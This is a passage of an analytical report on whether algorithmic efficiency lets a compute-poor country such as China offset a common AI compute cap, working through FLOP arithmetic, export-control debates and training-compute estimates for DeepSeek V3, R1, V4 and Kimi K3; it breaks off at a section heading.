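# Whether algorithmic efficiency makes compute caps less binding on a compute-poor AI power

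## What a compute cap limits and when it binds

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computation used to build or run artificial intelligence. Several governments have written laws that count computation, and researchers have drafted treaties that would limit it, but the United States and China have not agreed on a cap. Support for limits grew in 2026, when AI systems began to speed up the development of their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries accept limits on the rate of progress and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

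The United States has several times as much compute as China, but a familiar argument holds that Chinese laboratories make up part of the difference by getting more out of each chip. If so, a common cap, meaning the same numerical limit for both countries, would remove the American advantage and leave the Chinese one in place. The argument comes from the debate over American export controls, which keep advanced chips from China. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that the strong, cheap models of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek encouraged people who thought efficient methods had undercut those controls. But export controls restrict only China, while a common cap applies to both countries, so conclusions about one policy do not carry over to the other without some arithmetic.

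### Compute, training and inference

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, distinguishes two meanings of "compute." The first is hardware, meaning chips and the data centers that hold them. The second is the amount of calculation the hardware performs to complete a task. Engineers count that amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The article compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled. In that analogy, a chip's rating in operations per second is the car's speed.

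*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). At the same rate, 1,600 of those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 73 days. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely.

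Developers use compute in two phases, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text or other data. Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first and longest stage, with smaller amounts for later refinements such as fine-tuning on particular tasks. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A single answer needs very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and over its lifetime its answers can together use far more compute than its training did. A country with many chips can therefore build larger models and run more copies of the models it has.

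Regulators care about training compute because of scaling laws, which are statistical regularities linking the resources spent on training to a model's error on material it has not seen before. The error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. Practical abilities improve too, though with occasional jumps that are hard to predict. Compute is also easier to regulate than capabilities, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders can check it from the chips, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. For this reason, MIRI settles for limiting FLOP, though it would prefer to limit capabilities directly.

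Two teams that use the same number of FLOP may produce very different models if one has better methods or cleaner data. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory with 1 unit of compute and an efficiency of 3 can build what a laboratory with an efficiency of 1 builds with 3 units.

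Algorithmic efficiency has been rising fast everywhere. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. MIRI uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend.

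### What a cap can count

Suppose a compute-rich country has 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 1, while a compute-poor country has 1 unit and an efficiency of 3. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives them effective compute of 10 and 3, so the poorer country's better methods reduce the gap from tenfold to a little over threefold.

One way to restrain these countries is to limit the size of any single training run, as MIRI's draft agreement does. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires developers to declare any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, obtain approval in advance and accept monitoring. It also caps additional training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low compared with the compute used for some existing models. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, took about 5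 × 10^24. It estimates that a run at the 10^24 limit would cost around a million dollars.

Suppose the limit in the example is 1 unit per run. The rich country can no longer build a bigger model than the poor one. But it still has ten times the compute, so it can do ten such runs while the poor country does one, or do one and spend the other 9 units on experiments and serving users.

A cap on total stock is more restrictive. If each country may hold only 1 unit, the rich one has to switch off nine tenths of its chips and loses its parallel runs, experiments and inference as well as the large model.

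Limits on growth let countries keep the compute they already have. Their effect on the ratio between countries depends on whether they cap growth in proportion to existing compute or by a fixed amount. If two countries start with 10 units and 1 unit and each may double its compute every year, they have 20 and 2 after one year, and the ratio stays at ten. If each may instead add 1 unit a year, they have 12 and 3 after two years, and the ratio falls to four. Amodei's proposal resembles these limits, but it concerns the rate of AI progress and does not translate that rate into a quantity of chips.

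A cap could also apply only to the compute that laboratories use for research and development. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) considers this as one way for the United States to slow down while deployment continues as before. Such a cap would appeal to a compute-rich country because it could still use all its compute above the cap to run AI in the economy or the military. Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not divide neatly among parallel workers. If so, a cap would slow research by a smaller factor than it reduces research compute.

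### Thresholds in existing law

The best-known FLOP figure in force today is a threshold in the European Union's AI Act that is often mistaken for a cap. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties, including evaluating the model and monitoring incidents. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider can challenge the presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk.

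The Act does not forbid a company to train with 10^26 FLOP, or 10^27. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers enforce the Act's duties but do not turn its threshold into a cap on compute. American attempts followed the same design and fared worse. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 attached reporting duties to a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked it. California's legislature passed a bill with its own compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it.

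The European experience still offers two lessons for anyone drafting a real cap. The first is about which compute to count. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU counts all compute used to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A developer close to the limit could be over it by one method and under it by the other. Second, the drafters expected the threshold to become outdated. A recital to the Act (an explanatory passage, here in the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) calls for adjusting the threshold over time to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

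### The size of the gap

The example's ten-to-one ratio is a round number, but it is roughly realistic. The most detailed recent figures come from *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on December 2, 2026. The paper is about American export controls, so its scenarios describe restrictions on China alone. They are useful here because they estimate how much compute each side would have without a common cap.

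In Rhodium's first scenario, the United States takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent AI compute from the large US cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and narrows by 2030 to 5:1, or to 3:1 if China also scales up its own chip production. In the second scenario, the United States cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licenses for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which raises the 2027 gap from 6:1 to 12:1. The gap after that depends mostly on Chinese chip factories. By 2030 it is 17:1 if they expand slowly and 5:1 if they expand well.

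These ratios compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. The American total therefore seems to exclude American companies' data centers abroad, and a chip in Virginia that a Chinese firm rents might count toward both totals. A treaty would have to settle such cases, because a cap on chips inside a country's borders would bind China at a different point than a cap on chips available to its companies.

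Other estimates from late 2026 are similar. Parrack puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly 7 to 1. For a cap per training run, the largest single sites may matter more than national totals, and the gap between those sites looks larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that the flagship AI data center of Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

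If China had a threefold efficiency advantage, a compute gap of 7 to 1 would shrink to an effective gap of 2.3 to 1, and a gap of 12 to 1 would shrink to 4 to 1. The advantage would bring the two sides level without any cap only in the most favorable of Rhodium's 2030 outcomes for China, where the compute gap is 3 to 1.

### What a cap costs each side

A cap binds a country if that country would use more compute without it. In the example, assume that each country would put all its compute into one model. A cap of 5 units then binds the rich country but not the poor one. A cap of 1 unit binds the rich country severely but still does not bind the poor country, which has exactly 1 unit. A cap of 0.5 units binds both.

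To say how much a cap costs, one needs a rule that turns effective compute into capability. A simple candidate is

capability = k·log(efficiency × compute)

where k is a constant that sets the scale. Under this rule, each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability, so the second million chips bring less than the first. This is an assumption. Scaling laws make diminishing returns plausible, but they describe prediction error, and no law of nature says that useful abilities follow a logarithm.

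Take a country with efficiency e and compute C, and impose a cap K that is lower than C. Its capability was k·log(e × C) and is now k·log(e × K). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the cost is

k·(log e + log C) − k·(log e + log K) = k·log(C/K)

The efficiency term appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. What remains is the ratio between the compute the country would have had and the compute it may keep. With logarithms to base 2, the cost comes out in doublings of compute forgone, each of them worth k:

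| Cap (units) | Rich side's effective compute | Poor side's effective compute | Cost to rich side (doublings) | Cost to poor side (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1 |

In every row, the rich country loses more under the cap because it starts with more compute. Whether the poor country's efficiency is 1 or 30, a cap of 0.5 means that it loses one doubling and the rich country loses 4.3. So in this model, efficiency is not the reason a common cap is lighter for China.

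Efficiency does determine who leads once the cap is in place. At a cap of 5, the rich country remains ahead, 5 to 3. At a cap of 3, the two are level, and at any lower cap the poor country leads. Its lead stays at 3 to 1 for any cap of 1 or below, because tightening the cap then cuts both countries' compute by the same proportion. With equal efficiency, a cap of 1 would have produced a tie. So a government in the rich country that cares mainly about staying ahead has a reason to worry about its rival's methods, even though they don't increase what the rich country itself loses under the cap.

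The formula should use the compute a country would have had at the date in question, which may be far more than it has today. If the poor country was about to grow from 1 unit to 2, a cap of 1 deprives it of a doubling. This baseline also affects which country a limit on growth would restrict more. In Rhodium's transactional scenario, Chinese compute grows faster than American compute, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 7 in 2027 to 5 or 3 in 2030. A rule that held both countries to the same low percentage of growth would keep the ratio near 7 and restrict China more than the United States. With tight export controls and slow Chinese factories, the ratio instead rises from 12 to 17, and the same rule would restrict the United States more.

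The exact cancellation of efficiency depends on the assumption that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If capability rises with the square root instead, a cap of 0.5 lowers the poor country's capability by 0.51 points when its efficiency is 3, but by only 0.29 when its efficiency is 1. In this case, higher efficiency makes the loss larger because each chip the country gives up would have supplied more effective compute. If capability flattens out faster than a logarithm does, higher efficiency makes the loss smaller. The logarithm is the dividing line between these cases, which makes it a fair starting point but is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact cancellation. The derivation also assumes that efficiency is the same for small and large training runs, but some improvements in method may help only at large scale.

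### When the aim is a fixed level of capability

The result changes if the question is whether a country can reach a particular level of capability at all. In *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, Hampton (2025) argued that relative capability is what counts if Washington wants export controls to keep China behind, but that algorithmic progress could undermine the controls if the aim is to keep China from acquiring certain capabilities altogether. Hampton used the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order as a proxy for a dangerous level and thought that China might reach its equivalent within a few years through better algorithms, without advanced chips.

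The same reasoning applies to a common cap. Suppose the level in question requires 2 units of effective compute. The rich country needs 2 physical units, and the poor country needs two thirds of a unit. A cap of 5 lets both reach the level and a cap of 0.5 stops both, but a cap of 1 stops only the rich country. In this case the popular argument is correct that the cap restrains the efficient side less, because that side needs less compute.

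This is the case that matters for treaties about safety. MIRI's thresholds are meant to prevent anyone from training a superintelligence, regardless of who is ahead, and MIRI concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP that would take. If two countries differ in efficiency, the cap has to be low enough to stop the more efficient one, so a rival's efficiency does make the cap more restrictive. In the example, a cap just under 2 units would keep the rich country below the level and cut its compute by 2.3 doublings. To keep the poor country below it as well, the cap must be under two thirds of a unit, which cuts the rich country's compute by 3.9 doublings and the poor country's by 0.6.

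A fixed cap becomes less binding as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the same physical compute yields nine times the effective compute after two years. At the slower rate of one doubling every nine months, it yields a little over six times as much. Under the cap of 0.5 units, the poor country starts with an effective 1.5 and passes the level of 2 after about three months. The rich country starts at 0.5 and passes that level exactly a year later, because at threefold annual growth it takes a year to make up a threefold gap in efficiency. To hold effective compute steady, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year or slow the improvement of algorithms. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and gives progress in the meantime as one reason to start with a low cap.

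Whether a common cap would favor China in practice therefore depends on three claims that people often conflate. The first is that Chinese laboratories are actually more efficient, and do not merely have less compute to report. The second is that this advantage would last under a cap, when American laboratories would have strong reason to copy the better methods and both sides would have less compute to find new ones. The third is that training compute is the right thing to count, even though a developer can also increase capability by using more compute for inference.

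## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: a strong model on limited chips

The belief that Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip rests largely on two models that DeepSeek released within a month of each other. V3, from December 2024, is a general language model. R1, from January 20, 2025, is V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer had already acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when they were the best AI chips in the world. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

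DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers after the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. It is about as fast as the H100 at the arithmetic used in AI, but it exchanges data with neighboring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Much of the engineering in V3 deals with this slower data exchange. Under a cap on FLOP, only techniques that reduce the amount of arithmetic would help a developer, not those that get the same arithmetic done faster.

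### How V3 saved compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them using parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

It does this with a design called a mixture of experts, which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. In most layers of the model, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 257 small ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. The model scores how well each of the other 256 matches the token, sends the token to the eight best matches, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

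If a few experts in such a model attract most of the tokens, the chips that hold them are overloaded while the rest sit idle. Earlier mixture-of-experts models were trained with a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bias, positive or negative, that affects only which experts the model picks. After every training step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

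Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token. Meta's dense Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, takes 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many, and the DeepSeek team considers V3 at least comparable in performance. The mixture-of-experts design goes back to earlier work at Google and elsewhere, but DeepSeek pushed it further than others had in public.

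The second technique saves memory. While a model writes an answer, it stores numbers about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. V3 compresses this store to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the big Llama model, so a 100,000-token document takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The compression does not reduce FLOP, and it increases the arithmetic needed while the model is writing, according to *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. The technique may have made the model better than other ways of shrinking the store would have, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust DeepSeek's own experiments on this.

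DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits were usual. An H800 can in theory perform 8-bit operations twice as fast, and the numbers take up half the space. But they increase rounding error, especially when a few unusually large values force all the others into a coarse scale. DeepSeek limited this error by scaling the numbers in small groups, adding up partial results at higher precision, and leaving the most sensitive parts of the model in their original format. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training gave. A FLOP cap would still count each 8-bit multiplication as one operation, so using 8-bit numbers would not lower V3's total unless the treaty weighted operations by their precision.

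The last problem was communication. V3's experts are spread across many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and back in layer after layer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that this is harder than with dense models because a larger mixture of experts needs more chips without doing more arithmetic per token. A larger dense model also gives each chip more arithmetic per token, which keeps communication a small share of the work. Epoch AI calculated that sending V3's data over the slower of the cluster's two networks could have taken longer than the whole 55-day training run.

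DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending each token to experts on at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines. It hid most of the remaining delay by splitting the work into small batches, so that a chip could compute on one batch while the data for another was in transit. Both techniques reduce the time chips sit idle without changing the number of operations.

| Technique | What it saves | Does it lower training FLOP? |
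|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic per token | Yes |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory while the model writes | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Time per operation, and memory | No |
| Overlapping communication with computation | Time that chips spend waiting | No |

Better data and training objectives can also raise a model's quality per FLOP. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 to predict the token after next as well as the next one, and found that this improved the model. Such methods would help a developer under a FLOP cap, but the clearest numbers are for V3's mixture of experts.

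Under a cap on the stock of chips, by contrast, all of these techniques would help, because a country that gets more arithmetic out of each chip can train a larger model with its allowance. But some of the gain only makes up for the H800's weakness. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article, describes V3's custom communication software as compensating for that weakness. An American laboratory with unrestricted chips had less need of such software, so having it would not put DeepSeek ahead under an equal cap.

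### Training compute and the six-million-dollar figure

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Two go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct the parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This simple rule leaves out some of the operations in the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier ones. DeepSeek's fuller count of 250 billion operations per token gives a total of 3.7 × 10^24. By either estimate, V3 used more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement but well under half of the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

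The technical report also lists the chip time used in training: 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for later refinements. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

These numbers are consistent with each other, though many people doubted them. Epoch AI calculated that the chips must have run at about 23% of their maximum 8-bit speed, which is unspectacular, and said the costs were, if anything, high for a model of this design. Zhao and colleagues report 39% to 44%, depending on how one counts attention, but they measure against the 16-bit maximum, which is half as high. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm that DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that DeepSeek's methods would make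 the reported efficiency possible on that hardware.

People have drawn misleading comparisons with the $5.6 million figure, which is only the rental value of the chips during the final run. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning enough chips to do that research. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consultancy, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had about 50,000 chips of the generation that includes the H100 and H800. Those numbers come from anonymous industry sources, but even if they are several times too high, the final run was a small part of what DeepSeek needed to build V3.

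The 8-bit method gives an idea of how much compute the experiments could take. DeepSeek tested it by training two smaller models, the larger with about 230 billion parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens. A model of that size takes 155 billion operations per token. Training it twice, once in each number format, would need about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or around 8% of V3's pre-training compute, for a test of only one technique. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A common cap that counted research compute would restrict such experiments too.

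### What R1 added

DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason this way without first studying any worked examples.

At each step, the model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a simple program can check the result. It wrote 16 answers to each. The program gave every answer a reward, mainly for being correct, and training then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

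advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, with limits on how far the model may shift. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A common older method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and compute the second model would need.

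R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches, so part of the improvement comes from using more compute for each answer. Those answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning, and R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

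A revised version of the R1 paper reports that training R1 took 147,000 H800 hours, about 5% of the hours that went into V3, worth $294,000 at the same rental price. That figure excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model. US agencies have claimed that distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs, hid part of DeepSeek's cost. However, one outside researcher said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that the recipe for reasoning probably works well enough without distillation.

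Before DeepSeek published those hours, Epoch AI had estimated that the main reinforcement learning stage used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding V3's pre-training gives the total of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI still uses for R1. The estimate assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, far more than the revised paper reports. If the 147,000 hours had run at the same speed as V3's pre-training, they would have added about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total closer to 3.5 × 10^24. The true addition is probably smaller, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when a model is generating answers. MIRI's draft would allow 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, so a stage like R1's might exceed that limit only slightly, or not at all.

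Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train o1, the reasoning model that R1 roughly matched. That is ten times its estimate for R1. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a speculative guess, based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the additional training took relatively little compute. OpenAI has not confirmed the o1 figure.

### The argument of January 2025

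V3 had attracted little notice outside the field, but R1 caused alarm. By January 27, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. The Dispatch's *AI's Emerging Paradox* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had challenged the assumption that the best AI needs massive computing resources.

Some commentators went further and argued that limits on compute are self-defeating. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that engineers who can't get more chips have to find better methods, while those with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well. On this view, the American controls were speeding up Chinese progress, and once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the chips and the efficient methods.

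The best-known reply came from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He accepted DeepSeek's figure for the final run and praised V3's engineering, but denied that V3 broke with the trend in training costs. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. The American models that V3 came close to were roughly a year old, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much to train. He judged that V3's lower quality accounted for another factor of about two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train.

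On Amodei's assumptions, V3 was ahead of the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million, eight times V3's cost. But if V3 was as good as Sonnet and costs were falling threefold a year, V3 should have cost a third as much as Sonnet. It would then have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $17 million, which "a few" tens of millions suggests it did. So the argument depends heavily on his judgment that V3 was the weaker model. His fourfold trend also includes better hardware and better use of it, which lower the cost of training without reducing the FLOP that a cap would limit.

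Amodei was not neutral, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had called for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier. Outsiders also could not check what Sonnet had cost. CSIS, which did not have the same stake, also found that V3's gains continued a longstanding trend and were surprising because they came from a Chinese laboratory. But CSIS quoted Amodei in support and drew on sources at American laboratories, so its view is not fully independent of his.

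The other reply was that DeepSeek's success had depended on advanced chips. CSIS blamed the first version of the export controls, which left the H800 legal for about a year. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) argued that the restrictions had encouraged useful innovation in areas that richer companies neglected, but that DeepSeek had still needed highly sophisticated chips. RAND's commentary *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) added that DeepSeek was short of these chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint. RAND also argued that if scarcity produced better methods, small startups would be leading the field.

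Defenders of the controls disagreed about how scarce DeepSeek's chips were. Amodei thought that DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many as the major American companies and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. DeepSeek's own engineers give some support to RAND. Zhao and colleagues write that V3's training network was designed to hold 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" meant they installed only a little over two thousand.

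### From export controls to a common cap

Brookings, Amodei and RAND are arguing about restrictions on China alone, and none of them considers a cap that would also bind American laboratories. CSIS's conclusions are also about export controls. These arguments have different implications for a shared cap than for restrictions on China alone.

If scarcity makes engineers more efficient, as Brookings argues, a common cap would push American engineers to become more efficient too, and any Chinese advantage that came from having fewer chips should shrink. The Brookings argument is therefore stronger against export controls than against a common cap.

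The replies to Brookings are also somewhat weaker if both countries must train within the same compute limit. Amodei and RAND both reassured readers that American companies could adopt DeepSeek's methods and apply them to far more chips. That is a good answer under export controls, but under a shared limit there are no extra chips, and the side with better methods leads. Participants in the January 2025 debate did not need to settle which side had better methods, because the United States would probably stay ahead either way under export controls.

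V3 was clearly more efficient than the American models whose compute was public. Llama 3 70B, a smaller dense model from Meta, took about twice as much training compute as V3 and performed considerably worse, according to Epoch AI. But Meta was not the most efficient American developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic published little about their methods. RAND suggested that American companies might already have made similar advances and kept them private. CSIS stated that US firms had independently discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques, though others were new.

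R1's low price doesn't prove that it was much more efficient than OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60, but Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

The estimates of training compute look more favorable to DeepSeek. If o1 took ten times as much compute as R1, ordinary progress explains only part of the gap. At a threefold improvement per year, the roughly seven months between the releases of GPT-4o and V3 account for about a factor of two, which leaves a factor of five. However, this rests on a guess about o1. It also compares models that the companies chose to release, and a company with plenty of chips may use more compute than it needs. Judging the effect of a common cap requires comparing what each laboratory could have built with the same compute in January 2025, and nobody has published that experiment.

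The most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI, which compared V3 with the leading American laboratories' models at the time. Its best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind those laboratories in software efficiency. This too is only an estimate, but it makes V3 poor evidence for a Chinese advantage. Although DeepSeek became famous for a stronger claim, V3 shows only that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the best American methods.

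The difference changes the outcome of the earlier example, where an efficiency of 3 put the compute-poor country ahead under a common cap of 1 unit. At threefold progress per year, a six-month lag corresponds to an efficiency of about 0.6. The compute-rich country's effective lead would then be about 17 to 1 without a cap. The same cap would reduce that lead to 1.7 to 1 but not reverse it.

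## DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3: the gap in 2026

V3 and R1 are now almost two years old, and Chinese methods may have overtaken American ones since then. Two newer models help test whether they have. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Both came close enough to the best American models to revive the argument of January 2025.

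### Size, compute and design

V4 has a large version, V4-Pro, and a small one, V4-Flash. Both are mixtures of experts, like V3. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives their active parameters and training tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter and token yields an estimate for V4-Pro:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro's training compute is about three times V3's and nearly ten times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. It is just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but may well be over it by the EU's method, which also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

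The same rule gives these estimates for the earlier models, including K3's predecessor, for which *Kimi K2* (2025) supplies the figures:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
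| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

K3's training compute is harder to estimate because Moonshot's announcement gives no token count. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active, according to the newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, it took about 10^25 FLOP, and if it trained on as many as V4-Pro, about 2 × 10^25.

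The most original part of V4 is its attention mechanism. In a standard model, every token attends to all earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. V4 alternates two kinds of layer that need less computation. One merges the stored numbers for every 4 tokens into a single entry, quickly scores all the entries, and attends only to the 1,024 with the highest scores. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer selects from 250,000 entries, and the second attends to about 7,800. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed, and a tenth of the memory.

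Sparse attention, which people often cite as proof of Chinese efficiency, mostly reduces the compute needed to run V4 rather than to train it. In Osmonbekov (2026), *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, the analyst Brendan Burke says that Chinese laboratories cut the calculations in attention by an order of magnitude because they had too little compute to do without the savings. V4's figures support savings of that size for long texts. But DeepSeek began training V4 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, where attention is a much smaller share of the computation, and switched to the sparse method only when it reached 64,000. The savings would therefore help a country much more under a cap on its stock of chips than under a cap on training FLOP.

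For training, the better comparison is between V4-Flash and V3.2, before either model's final refinements. DeepSeek ran both on the same 24 tests, and V4-Flash, the smaller and newer model, scored higher on 17, though it scored lower on some coding and mathematics tests. V3.2 builds on V3's original training run. Epoch AI puts the compute of V3.1, the version in between, at 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so V4-Flash did better with about 30% less compute. DeepSeek's methods have clearly improved, but this comparison can't show whether they improved faster than other developers' methods.

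Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) puts K3's "scaling efficiency" at about 2.5 times K2's. Part of the gain comes from K3's attention layers, three quarters of which keep a fixed-size running summary instead of looking back at every token, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Another part comes from letting each layer read the output of much earlier layers directly, whereas a conventional model passes information along one layer at a time. K3 also spreads its knowledge over 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token. Better data and training recipes account for the rest.

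K2 and K3 came out a year apart, so by Moonshot's own figure its methods improved at about the field's usual rate of 2.5- to 3-fold a year.

### How far behind the models are

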